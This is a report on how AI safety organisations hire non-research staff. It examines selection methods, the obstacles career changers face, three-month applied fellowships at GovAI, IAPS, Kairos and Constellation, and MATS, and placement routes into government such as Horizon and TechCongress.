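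Part of the disagreement is about promotion. An accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but an experienced manager will expect promotion, usually to a job that involves strategy. The sceptic thought that an organisation hiring for competence alone would have to limit such a person's prospects or risk putting them in charge of decisions they did not understand. This concern is reasonable for a future chief executive, but it is a weaker reason to reject someone for a two-year job running events, since the organisation will have seen two years of their work before it has to decide on a promotion.

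Critics of the emphasis on context also point out that other social movements have many experienced organisers. People who have built coalitions, trained volunteers and run campaigns for a labour union or an environmental group have skills that advocacy organisations need, and some have already moved from one cause to another. One interviewee, who did more hiring than any of the others, said experience at a nonprofit was the best sign of a good operations candidate. Such candidates already know about grant cycles and charity rules.

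The Kairos and Constellation organiser answers that AI safety is harder to learn than other causes because newcomers start with particularly mistaken ideas about its priorities. For example, a campaigner who had spent ten years suing polluters might start planning a case against an AI company without knowing that people in the field disagree about lawsuits. Some think that lawsuits put useful pressure on AI companies, while others fear that they make the companies defensive without making their models safer. But a colleague could explain this disagreement in an afternoon, so the organiser's answer is a better reason to pair newcomers with someone who knows the field than to reject them.

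According to *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, many hiring managers filling senior posts would probably prefer a less experienced person who knows the field. It says they worry about arguing over strategy with an older newcomer, whose mind they expect to be harder to change. Assuming this of an individual candidate is unfair and could be unlawful age discrimination.

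### Referrals and written applications

Referrals help reduce this uncertainty for employers. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* guesses that 30 to 50 per cent of paid jobs in the field never go through an open hiring round. Some go to one of a few candidates whom colleagues recommend, and others grow out of volunteering, a small contract or a project the person raised money for. Open rounds take a lot of staff time, and managers often believe they already know most of the people who could do the job. Managers also want to avoid firing anyone, because funders may see a dismissal as a sign of bad management.

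Ben West, who hires generalists, described the trade-off in a reply to Marais. He wants to attract highly skilled people, but putting "senior" in a job title attracts people with long careers and puts off talented younger ones. An advertisement that says "apply if you can do X" mostly tests applicants' confidence. If he asks people he trusts for recommendations, they understand what he means, but then he never hires from outside his circle.

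Volunteering works in a similar way. One organiser of educational programmes, commenting on the Kairos and Constellation post, had struggled with outside hires because they lacked context. The organiser began to watch which volunteers got things done and recruit them, and later ran volunteer days for this purpose. Watching people work is more informative than reading about them, but it works only for candidates who have free time and live nearby, which may rule out a 45-year-old with children and a full-time job.

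Employers who do hold open rounds have found written applications less useful since AI tools became common. Tailoring a cover letter used to take effort, so applicants who did it were likely to be more capable than those who sent the same letter everywhere. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines this on Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers. Before large language models arrived, employers there were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job, but afterwards they were not. In a simulation where employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications, they hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

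In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a cover-letter tool that a large online labour platform gave to some of its workers. The tool made their letters match the job advertisements more closely. After the platform introduced it, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' histories.

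A freelance job can start within days, so these results may not fully apply to a think tank that spends months on a hire and has several other chances to assess applicants. But a think tank rejects most applicants based on written material, which is where the tools do the most damage. Recruiters in the field have received CVs that matched the job description too perfectly to be real. An applicant who honestly describes an unusual history may now look worse by comparison.

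### How well interviews and work tests predict performance

Psychologists have compared selection methods across many occupations by their validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work. A validity of zero means that the method is useless, and one means that it predicts performance perfectly. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report the highest average validity, 0.42, for structured interviews. In these, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and is scored in the same way. Tests of job knowledge come next at 0.40, and work samples, which the field calls work tests, score 0.33. Unstructured interviews score 0.19, and years of experience 0.07.

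These figures are lower than older ones, such as 0.54 for work samples. Newer data explain some of the changes. Others arose because earlier reviewers had often inflated the results by applying a correction suited to studies of applicants, when about 80 per cent of the studies tested people who already had the job. Some psychologists think the new estimates depend on too many subjective choices, particularly for intelligence tests. Validity also varies widely between settings, and in about one in ten, structured interviews have a validity below 0.18.

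The figure for years of experience weakens one argument for hiring senior people. Fifteen years in a job is a poor guide to how well someone will do the next one, so employers should ask what the person achieved and can now do. The high score for job knowledge tests gives some support to those who value context, at least for jobs that need it, but it also suggests that employers should test for context directly. For example, a candidate for programme director could read two real proposals and say which one deserves funding and why. That would be fairer to outsiders than counting the conferences they have attended. Five interviewees on the employers' side described questions about values that in practice rewarded attending events, taking part in programmes and using the right vocabulary.

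Better recruitment methods may matter more than a larger number of applicants. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations that call their work urgent do not hire and train strong candidates as technology companies did during the pandemic. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many applicants with excellent credentials lack context or a particular skill, and that organisations struggle to manage more people. Another participant argued that the best applicants would not be noticeably worse if only a tenth as many people applied, and someone else supported closing applications after the first 70.

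A simple calculation can test that idea. Suppose an employer scores every applicant by one method and hires the highest scorer, and that scores and performance follow a normal distribution. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average applicant the new employee would be expected to perform. A person one standard deviation above the average is better than about 84 per cent of applicants.

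| Method | Validity | 70 applicants | 700 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Work test | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

If an employer uses a structured interview, increasing the number of applicants from 70 to 700 would improve the hire by about a third of a standard deviation. An employer with 70 applicants would gain more, about 0.55 standard deviations, by replacing an unstructured interview with a structured one, and wouldn't have to interview another 630 people. In practice no one interviews 700 candidates, and an employer who used CVs to make a shortlist would gain less from the larger pool than the table suggests.

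Combining methods helps further. Sackett and colleagues examined every combination of up to five common methods, including structured interviews and tests of intelligence and integrity, and found an average validity of 0.47. A small organisation could get much of this benefit from one short work test and one well-planned interview. An eighth interview would probably add little new information.

Employers in the field agree about work tests more than about anything else, at least for operations jobs. 80,000 Hours says that nearly all the organisations it works with use them and usually pay candidates for their time. In many tests, employers set more work than anyone can finish, to see what a candidate does first, and ask for notes on the candidate's reasoning. The notes also help employers spot candidates who have let an AI tool do the thinking. 80,000 Hours has seen test answers that were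 barely edited AI output. Employers can allow AI tools, as most jobs now do, and then ask candidates to defend their answers in an interview.

Work tests suit experienced candidates best. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start. A junior programme manager who has never drawn up a budget will fail a budgeting test, however quickly they might learn. Structured interviews can work for beginners if the questions are about situations they could have met, such as a student event they organised going wrong, though it is unclear whether these interviews predict job performance as well for beginners as for experienced people.

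Trial periods come closest to the job. One established organisation flew its two leading candidates in to work beside the team for a week. This can reveal a lot about how candidates treat colleagues, but people with jobs, young children or visa problems may have to drop out. Short contracts are easier to fit around other commitments. Mark Aiken, a career changer himself, suggested in reply to Marais that organisations hire outsiders to write a communications strategy, review standard contracts or improve the hiring process. The organisation would get useful work even if it did not keep the person.

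Long hiring processes also take up a lot of applicants' time. If 500 people each put in four hours applying for a job, that is 2,000 hours in total, roughly a year of full-time work, and 499 of them get nothing for it. Employers can make some of that time useful by passing on the names of good candidates. Coefficient Giving turned down the 80,000 Hours writer for a job in 2018 but recommended him to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired him.

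### Changing career from outside

In late 2025, Marais, a freelance web designer, decided to move into AI safety after watching a video about a scenario for the next few years of AI. She took an introductory course in effective altruism and had calls with two advisory services, Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. Both said the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw them in job advertisements. They advised her to put volunteering first and learn more about AI safety.

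She then did two substantial unpaid projects. For AISafety.com, she interviewed users and redesigned the events page. For another group, she redesigned and rebuilt the whole website and set up a database for signatures. She also went to conferences, redid her portfolio and took a short BlueDot course, while treating her paid work as a side project. After six months she had had promising conversations but had no paid contract in the field.

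People also kept advising Marais to write in public to show that she was committed and could think clearly. She doubted that this was a good use of time for somebody in, say, operations. West agreed that the advice was too general. He would tell applicants to show they have succeeded at the work they want to do, which usually doesn't involve writing. Recruiting may be an exception, because it is hard for people to show from outside that they are good at it.

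Her experience is common among the professionals who have described their attempts. Of 18 people interviewed in 2026, seven eventually felt unable to keep trying. Three had obtained a career-change grant or a paid fellowship, and five had started their own projects. Public health officials often have to act quickly on new problems with poor information, yet another person, with more than 20 years in public health, heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work.

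Marais worried that organisations could exploit people who care about the cause and believe they must work for free to get a job. Karen Maria Alston, a communications executive making the same move, asked whether the field was selecting people who could get through a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais thought such selection might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a few donors, where jobs are insecure anyway. But people can also get through uncertainty because they have savings or a partner's salary, which don't make them better at running a programme.

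Several services try to shorten the process. Successif and High Impact Professionals help experienced people move into the field but have few places. Agile for Good connects experienced consultants with younger people who know the field, so that each can supply what the other lacks. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace, runs activities for professionals changing career, according to BlueDot Impact. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes Lateral Workshop, a free three-day programme for people considering the move. Attending it would be much easier for someone with a family than spending several months in another city.

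Advice helps most when it directs people to real jobs or tells them that there are few. Marais's two advisers may have been right that organisations needed a web designer, but an organisation can need a better website without having the budget or plans to pay for one. An adviser could check by asking three employers whether they would pay for the work in the next six months. If none would, the client could decide not to spend half a year volunteering.

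### Do AI tools favour senior candidates?

Many people expect AI tools to reduce demand for junior staff, since the tools can already draft memos, summarise meetings and write simple code. The best evidence from hiring is indirect. When cover letters became less informative, the employers whom Cui and colleagues studied turned to work histories, so graduates who could write a thoughtful letter lost one of their few ways to compete with experienced applicants. But the study concerns how employers choose among applicants, and they may still want as many juniors as before.

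The tools could also let one experienced person do more work. Marais used the coding tool Claude Code to build one website by herself and planned to use it for the other. A design firm might once have given some of that work to a junior developer. But the tools also let a capable beginner produce work that used to take years of practice, and an organisation with little money may prefer to hire the beginner. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much checking the work needs. A junior communications officer can draft ten press releases in a morning, but someone with experience still has to check whether any of them would offend a senator.

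The scarcity of junior posts in AI safety in June 2026 doesn't show that AI tools have reduced their number, because a single day's count cannot show a trend. A lack of experienced supervisors, which MATS reported among technical organisations, could also explain the scarcity. Tracking job advertisements over several years would be a better test. If AI tools are responsible, junior posts should have declined most in work that is mostly drafting and scheduling, and least in work that depends on meeting people.

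## Three-month programmes for non-research staff

Paid programmes let people try a new field full time and prove themselves in it, which few could afford to do unpaid for months. In 2026 GovAI opened its London fellowship to people heading for non-research jobs, Kairos and Constellation started a residency for generalists, and IAPS advertised an applied track for the following spring. Each programme lasts about three months, during which participants do a practical project, learn about the field and look for their next job.

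Earlier programmes did little for the staff employers say they lack. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos and Constellation list the seven non-research fellowships in their April 2026 count. Two were for founders, and two prepared people for policy work in the United States and the EU. The others trained journalists, communications staff and students who organise university groups. None was mainly for operations staff, programme managers or research managers.

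### GovAI's applied track

GovAI called the track a trial in its annual report. It wanted people who had worked in communications, advocacy, events, fundraising or similar jobs in other fields and needed to learn about AI governance and meet people in it. It also invited researchers who wanted to change direction. The first fellows were at the London office from 8 June to 28 August 2026.

GovAI offered each fellow £12,000, or £1,000 a week, the same as it pays research fellows. It also paid for travel to London and provided weekday lunches and a desk, but did not list housing among the benefits. It can sponsor three-month work visas and sometimes adapts the arrangements for senior people who could not otherwise take part.

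GovAI paired each fellow with a mentor from its staff or network. Fellows spent the first two weeks deciding which project would be most valuable, with advice from the mentor and the fellowship team, and the remaining ten weeks carrying it out. They also had weekly seminars on AI governance, Q&A sessions with experts, workshops on practical skills and meetings where fellows gave feedback on each other's unfinished work. If these activities took one day a week, a fellow had 40 working days for the project during those ten weeks.

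GovAI gave applicants four examples of past projects: organising an event, managing a piece of policy engagement work, writing a communications strategy for a new AI safety organisation, and writing memos on a policy under discussion. It published these examples before the first applied cohort arrived, so some earlier fellows had evidently done practical projects without a separate track. GovAI was open to other ideas if applicants could explain how the project would prepare them for a non-research career.

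Selection began with a written application and an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. Applicants who passed did a paid work test at home and then a remote interview. GovAI looked for useful expertise, excellent work in the applicant's own field and openness to feedback. It also looked for judgement, meaning the ability to choose between projects and to tell which were feasible.

The automated assessment tests abstract reasoning, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, and applicants to the research track also take one. GovAI needs a quick way to narrow down a very large number of applications, and reasoning ability is useful in most jobs. But the assessment comes before the work test, so it could eliminate an excellent event organiser before anyone at GovAI has seen a sample of their work. GovAI could check for this by giving the work test to a few applicants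 who narrowly failed the assessment.

### What GovAI changed

In the first call, GovAI told applicants they would work on projects of their own choice. For winter 2027, it advertised projects pitched by GovAI or its partners. It added that the first cohort's projects, in summer 2026, had already included some from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), FAR.AI (an AI safety research organisation) and an AI governance group at Oxford.

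The change was probably not a response to the first cohort's results. Applications for the winter programme closed on 12 July, when the summer fellows were only five weeks into their twelve-week programme. GovAI had also started preparing for partner projects much earlier. *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a GovAI job advertisement from early 2026, lists asking staff and outside contacts for project suggestions among the manager's duties.

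Fellows may still have some choice. In a job advertisement that closed in September, GovAI said fellows on both tracks work on projects of their choice after two weeks of exploration. Most likely, a fellow chooses a project from a list and then agrees the details with the partner.

The projects have also become more varied. The winter examples include designing a training programme for policymakers and building software to automate an organisation's internal work. GovAI lists two funders, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, among the organisations that have submitted projects for summer 2027. Both have been expanding their grantmaking teams, so a fellow who does well on one of their projects might have a realistic chance of a job there.

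GovAI has also narrowed the track's purpose. It now advises people who want to do policy-focused research, or to present research to policymakers, to apply to the research track, because its own researchers handle policy engagement. Yet the same notice lists policy engagement professionals among the staff the field most needs. The advice fits how GovAI divides its work better than it fits organisations such as IAPS, which advertised a separate job for a policy director. For applicants who want that kind of job, it is worth looking closely at the individual projects, because managing an engagement project on the applied track could be better preparation than writing a report.

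GovAI also added reference checks to the selection process for winter 2027 and began to call the £12,000 a salary instead of a stipend. It does not appear to have published an account of the first applied cohort like its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, which describes the work of earlier research fellows. Future applicants and hosts would learn more from a short list of the 2026 applied projects, with a note on whether each partner used the result, than they do from the advertisements.

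### The IAPS applied track

IAPS will take up to 45 fellows across its research and applied tracks from 22 February to 14 May 2027. IAPS describes the applied track as hands-on policy work in which plans may change as events unfold. Each research fellow produces a substantial piece of research, while applied fellows join their supervisors' current projects. Former fellows have run policy workshops, helped to assess grant applications and contributed to policy memos.

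IAPS supported practical projects before it advertised the track. Its call for summer 2026, which Opportunities for Africans reposted, mentions fellows who organised a conference for 200 people, advised a think tank on expanding into another country and improved the operations of a new AI policy organisation. One helped run a track II event, a meeting of influential people from different countries who do not formally represent their governments.

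All fellows begin with two weeks together in Washington. They then work in Washington, in London or from home, and meet their mentor and an IAPS manager every week. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, up from $15,000 and $22,000 in summer 2026. Those who work from the Washington or London office get another $3,000.

Applicants can express interest in both tracks and let IAPS decide which suits them. Some may be able to switch after receiving an offer if a particular project fits them well. This helps people, such as civil servants, whose past jobs combined research with other work.

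### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation ran the first Generator Residency in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with 27 residents. They designed it for generalists, including junior people who had not had a chance to show they could run a project. Residents received $6,000 a month, with housing and travel paid, and worked from Constellation's offices.

Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing and revising project pitches. They then carried out their projects alone or in small groups, with a budget and a mentor. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the organisers also planned to help residents find jobs, turn their projects into new organisations or hand the projects to existing ones. Some residents could continue for another three months.

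Some residents did jobs that employers already recognise. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation. He wrote job descriptions, set up a hiring system and contacted candidates. Eliana Du was chief of staff to the person who leads Constellation's events and visitor work. She handled email, helped with the search for a chief executive and prepared a worksheet for people about to join AI companies. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties, wrote a training course based on their answers and began piloting it.

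Most of the projects served the AI safety field, and few were about government. Two residents organised an eight-day programme in Washington for 15 technical specialists considering policy work, and another designed an exercise simulating how parts of the US government might respond to very rapid AI progress. Others worked on projects close to research, such as tools to study whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. The residency may well produce good programme managers and chiefs of staff, but an organisation looking for someone to work with Congress would probably find more suitable candidates elsewhere.

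### Field-building at Astra and MATS

Two established research fellowships have added places for field-building, meaning work that enlarges or organises the field. Constellation's Astra Fellowship pairs participants with senior advisers for projects of three to six months. Constellation lists field-building as a possible subject, alongside technical safety, governance and strategy, and pays fellows $8,400 a month.

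MATS has created a dedicated track because, according to *Founding & Field-Building*, the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to carry them out. Kairos and Constellation give a similar reason. The track opened with the cohort that ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, for which *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* advertised $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend rose to $6,400 for the next round, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*.

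A MATS fellow's work depends on the mentor. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, fellows who want to found a company start by imagining how AI development might go and which threats could arise. They choose one threat, compare ways to reduce it and finish with a strategy they can use to recruit co-founders and raise money. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes headhunting and talent projects, but some fellows can also join the research operations team at Resolution, an alignment research organisation, which is closer to an ordinary operations job.

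| Programme | Length | Place | Pay | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, applied track | 12 weeks | London | £12,000 | None advertised |
| IAPS, applied track | 12 weeks | Washington, London or remote | $18,000–24,000, plus $3,000 in an office | Fellows can apply |
| Generator Residency | 11 weeks | Berkeley | $6,000 a month, plus housing | Three months for some |
| MATS, winter 2027 | About 12 weeks | Mainly Berkeley and London | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Possible |

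### Who should choose the project

A fellow who proposes a project is likely to care about it and to know which of their skills it uses. Some jobs also involve choosing what to work on. Founders have to decide what to build, and programme managers at small organisations often decide which programmes to run. If somebody else sets the project, the programme learns less about the fellow's ability to make such decisions.

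But newcomers can't easily tell what the field needs. An experienced fundraiser who arrives in June has two weeks to find out which organisations need money, what each has already tried and whether it would accept help. Kairos and Constellation also think starting a project independently has become harder. In their view, a generalist could once find an obvious gap and fill it, but the field now has more organisations to coordinate with, which deters people without connections or a reputation.

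Projects set by an organisation avoid much of this searching. They also resemble ordinary employment, where staff usually work on problems others have chosen. But a host may submit work that is useful to it and teaches the fellow little. Updating a contact database for ten weeks might help the host a lot without showing a future employer that the fellow can manage a project.

IAPS combines the two approaches by assigning most fellows to their supervisor's existing work and accepting a few independent proposals from people with a particularly strong idea and the skills to carry it out alone. This seems a sensible default for non-research staff. Programmes for founders should give participants more choice of project, because people who can't find a good project in three months will probably struggle to find a good organisation to start.

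### Working inside a host organisation

Submitting a project takes less commitment than hosting a fellow. A partner can send GovAI a project description, and the fellow works on it in GovAI's office alongside other fellows. A hosted fellow works inside the partner's team and sees how colleagues make decisions, what they argue about and which tasks they neglect. The team also sees how the fellow handles ordinary setbacks, which is better evidence for a later reference than a finished document.

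A host can also give newcomers work they could not otherwise get. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* profiles 27 people, at least six of whom worked with an outside organisation such as RAND or the UK's AI Security Institute. One of them, Su Zeynep Cizem, joined The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, where she co-led the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international commitments against unacceptable AI risks, and launched it at the 80th UN General Assembly. A fellow working alone for three months would have struggled to assemble the contacts and staff for such a launch. The profile does not separate her contribution from her colleagues', so a future employer would have to ask the host what she did.

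A host's needs can also change halfway through a fellowship. Two Generator residents, Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran, helped the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about the future of AI, launch a plan for the years to 2040. They proofread the text, looked for faults on the website, checked some of the calculations by hand and helped with the launch event. After the launch, most of the remaining work was writing, which the host's team did, so the residents moved on to separate projects. A host with one deadline in the middle of a fellowship should agree on a second task before the fellow arrives.

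### One project from the problem to a pilot

In April 2026, before the residency began, Kairos and Constellation complained that the field matched people to jobs through personal networks and ad hoc referrals and regularly missed promising candidates. Bryan Sukidi, a resident who worked at Kairos, spent the summer working on a possible solution, a shared directory called Talent Commons.

Training programmes and employers assess thousands of people each year, and those assessments could help other organisations recruit. But organisations were exchanging them through individual requests and spreadsheets in about a dozen formats. Each organisation adds information about consenting applicants and participants to the directory, and recruiters can search all of it. By August, Sukidi had built the core of the platform and was working with MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programmes on an early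 pilot.

The project suited a three-month programme because Kairos had identified the problem, needed the directory for its own programmes and could maintain it after the residency. The first users were organisations Kairos already worked with, so Sukidi did not have to spend the summer looking for people willing to try an unfinished product.

The pilot had not yet shown whether the directory improves hiring. Kairos could count how many people got jobs after a recruiter found them there, and ask the recruiters whether they already knew those people. It should also watch for employers repeating one programme's mistakes. If a programme underrates an applicant and five employers read its assessment, the applicant could lose five chances instead of one. But a programme with 20 places and 30 excellent applicants could use the directory to recommend the ten it has to turn away.

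### Ten weeks is a short project

A three-month programme costs less than a year's salary and requires less commitment from participants, some of whom can take leave from a job and return if the field does not suit them. Organisations can also run two or three cohorts a year. Three months may be long enough for an experienced professional who mainly needs background knowledge and contacts.

Three months is short for many kinds of non-research work. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton used the Generator Residency to organise Lateral Workshop, an event for career changers, and scheduled it for 11 to 13 September, two weeks after the residency ended. Hiring can take even longer. GovAI closed applications for its winter fellowship in July and planned to announce decisions in October, so a fellow with ten weeks could not have followed that round from start to finish.

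IAPS reports that more than half of the fellows in its last cohort extended their stay by four to 12 weeks. Some may have needed more time to finish their projects, which could justify a month's extension. Others may not have found a job yet, in which case introductions to employers may help more than another month in the programme. MATS has offered extensions of six to 12 months for its field-building track, which makes sense for a new organisation that has a plan but no staff.

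Programmes without extensions should set smaller tasks. A fellow could run one event already in the host's calendar, write and test the selection process for a single post, or prepare one funding application. Each has a clear end within ten weeks and gives the fellow something to show employers. A complete communications strategy may be too ambitious unless someone on the host's staff is ready to carry it out.

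The long wait before a programme starts also affects who can take part. GovAI's winter fellows start in January, six months after the application deadline. That suits someone who has to give notice to an employer or arrange leave, but not someone who has already lost a job and needs an income soon.

### In person or remote

Fellows who work in the office meet people without arranging a call, and colleagues may ask them to help with something outside their project. IAPS says fellows in Washington count the relationships they form in the office among the most valuable parts of the programme. Those fellows chose to be there, so others might benefit less. But many employers in the field rely on personal recommendations, so these relationships matter more than they would in an open job market.

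Remote work lets people take part without leaving their families or paying rent in a second city. It also avoids some visa problems, because IAPS can hire remote fellows in many countries but cannot sponsor visas for its Washington or London offices. Remote fellows must still be able to enter the United States for the opening two weeks.

Operations work often involves problems that are hard to notice on a video call, such as a confusing reception desk or a speaker who has not arrived. Someone writing a fundraising plan loses less by working from home. IAPS's compromise of two weeks together followed by a choice of location therefore suits some projects better than others. The city also matters, since Berkeley is a good place to learn how AI safety organisations work but a poor place to learn how a congressional office decides which briefing to attend.

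### Experienced professionals or beginners

GovAI designed its applied track mainly for people who have professional skills but lack knowledge of the field. The Generator Residency also serves people who may know the field well but have never managed anything substantial. Employers want both knowledge and skills, so both approaches make sense, but the two groups need different teaching.

An events manager with ten years' experience can already book a venue but needs seminars on AI governance, introductions to employers and honest advice on which events are worth holding. A recent graduate who has run a university group may already know who should attend but has never had to negotiate a contract or tell a colleague that their work is late. The graduate needs a mentor who has done these things, and time to discuss mistakes. A programme that accepts both can pair them, as long as neither has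 to sit through training meant for the other.

IAPS accepts a particularly wide range of people. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows, ten of them senior. They include a second-year undergraduate and Yvette Bourcicot, a former official who led personnel policy for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians. Bourcicot worked with The Future Society on implementing state AI safety laws and on convening senior people to develop ways of verifying how AI is used, and few beginners could have convened that group. IAPS does not require policy experience for either track, but says that people who have it may be especially suited to the applied one.

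Experienced people usually give up more income to take part. GovAI's £12,000 works out to £52,000 a year, less than two-thirds of the lowest salary it advertised for a research manager. IAPS's rate for senior fellows works out to $104,000 a year, about three-quarters of the minimum salary for its policy director. A programme aimed mainly at experienced staff could pay more to fewer people, or allow part-time participation, as IAPS does in exceptional cases.

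### Help with finding a job

Some programmes help fellows look for work. At GovAI, research managers help fellows with their job searches and may recommend them when other organisations ask for candidates. IAPS fellows have weekly coaching that covers careers, and a few receive extra money while they move into a new job. The Generator Residency's organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have a full-time one within 12 months of finishing.

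GovAI has considered continuing career support after the fellowship, and included this among the projects it suggested for its new talent programme manager. This would fill a gap, because hiring often takes longer than the programme. A fellow who applied for a typical US federal post on the first day could finish the 12 weeks without an answer.

Fellows also have to divide their time between their projects and their job searches. A fellow who spends a day a week on applications loses a fifth of their project time, but one who ignores the job search until the last week may face months without pay. A mentor can reduce the conflict by choosing a project that produces what employers ask for. For example, someone seeking work in communications could leave with two published articles and a reference from the editor who worked on them.

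### When nobody uses the work

A fellow can finish a project on time, receive praise from a mentor and still produce something no one will use. This is most likely when the fellow chose the subject without speaking to anyone who would use the work, or when the work depends on somebody continuing it. A new organisation with three staff may like the communications strategy a fellow wrote but have nobody to write the articles it calls for. Software that automates a host's expenses can fail a month after the fellow leaves, and the staff may not know how to repair it.

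Partner projects reduce this risk but do not remove it. An organisation may submit an unimportant project because the help is free. Programmes could ask hosts to name who will use the result, the decision or event it is for, and who will maintain it later. Asking the host to contribute a small part of the fellow's pay would be a stricter test, though it could exclude the new organisations that most need help.

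Projects that help other people enter the field can be useful, but they need particular care because they will mostly increase competition for the same jobs unless employers create more. The Generator residents' projects of this kind included workshops for professionals, support for university groups, a directory of candidates and plans for further programmes. By contrast, a resident who sets up a hiring system for a new organisation helps to fill jobs that are already funded.

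### When hosts do not want to supervise beginners

Supervising fellows takes up the time of mentors, who are already scarce. Suppose an hour of a mentor's time is worth as much to the host as five hours of a fellow's, and a fellow works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 480 hours in total. If an experienced fellow needs two hours of supervision a week, they have to produce 120 hours of useful work to make up for the mentor's time. A beginner who needs five hours a week has to produce 300, well over half of their total hours. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a host may accept a former campaign manager and turn down a promising graduate.

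At IAPS, mentors have the final say on which fellows they work with. This prevents a reluctant mentor from neglecting a fellow for three months. It may also make beginners and people with unusual backgrounds harder to place, since mentors can prefer candidates similar to those they have supervised before.

Programme staff can take over part of the work, as GovAI's research managers do when they keep fellows to their deadlines. But research managers may know little about fundraising or press work, and GovAI prefers to hire managers with research experience. An applied track may need at least one manager who has run events or communications, or a budget to pay outside professionals for advice.

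Some Generator residents worked on the shortage of mentors directly. Harry Waterman recruited experienced generalists to supervise participants in SPAR, a part-time training programme. He also tested a way to match people leaving fellowships with projects that experts had suggested but lacked the time to do. A fellow who can work with an hour's guidance a week is valuable to such experts, but a complete beginner usually needs more.

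### When there is no job at the end

When a large cohort finishes a fellowship, its members can easily outnumber the suitable openings that month. The one-day count in June 2026 found only about four posts for people early in their careers, while the Generator Residency alone had 27 participants that summer, although other employers were also hiring and several residents were already experienced.

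Some participants go on to another fellowship. The 2026 group at IAPS includes people who had already taken part in programmes at GovAI or MATS. A second programme may teach something new to someone moving from technical research to policy, but it may only postpone the problem of finding a job for someone whose first fellowship did not lead to one. Programmes could distinguish between these cases by asking applicants who have already completed a fellowship what prevented employers from hiring them, and whether another three months would change that.

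Asking newcomers to produce something is a cheaper way to test them than a three-month programme. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* recommends encouraging people to do this unless another course or fellowship would be especially useful. It describes a competition in which the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tried to connect AI safety research with the decisions governments face. A competition suits people who write policy proposals, but it would show much less about whether someone can manage a budget or calm an angry conference speaker.

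Employers can also train people for work they already need done. In the same comment on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the organiser who recruited from volunteers described running a short course to train facilitators, then building the teaching team for a larger course on testing AI models from the people who had taken the short one. The training could be brief because it covered one task, and participants did not have to search for an employer afterwards.

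## Routes into government: placements, secondments and part-time courses

Employers want people who have worked in a government office, but few participants in the three-month programmes spend that time in one. Placement fellowships select people to work in a government office and usually pay them from outside funds. A secondment lends an employee to another organisation for a limited time. Part-time courses teach AI policy to people who already have government jobs.

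### From application to first day

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It has more than 100 current and former fellows. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reposts Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. The call describes each stage but doesn't give the cohort size.

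Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions. Horizon then held interviews, checked references and set a short paid work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows do not need policy experience, but the strongest applicants can show that they know their technology, whether from a job, a degree or their own study.

Training runs from January to March. It is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs while they learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work on technology policy.

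In April and May fellows look for a host. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Horizon reports that most fellows receive several offers and that nearly all find a place. Offices have good reason to take a fellow, since they get a full-time specialist without paying a salary.

Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays them, but the host supervises them and decides what they work on. A fellow who applied at the deadline and started on 1 July 2027 would wait ten months, about three times the average federal hiring time.

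Horizon opened a faster route in 2026 for people who already have relevant experience. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes full-time posts on AI security in the executive branch, starting as soon as possible after a July deadline. Pay starts at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows. Applicants must be American citizens, and Horizon prefers those who hold or have held a security clearance because they can start sooner. The programme should fill urgent posts faster, but it does little to bring new people into government, since Horizon encourages former officials to apply.

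### TechCongress and its older models

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its founder, Travis Moore, worked for a House Democrat for six years and told Roll Call that he was "increasingly underwater" as technology questions came up. He modelled the programme on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, which brings medical professionals to Congress for a year. TechCongress has placed 140 people.

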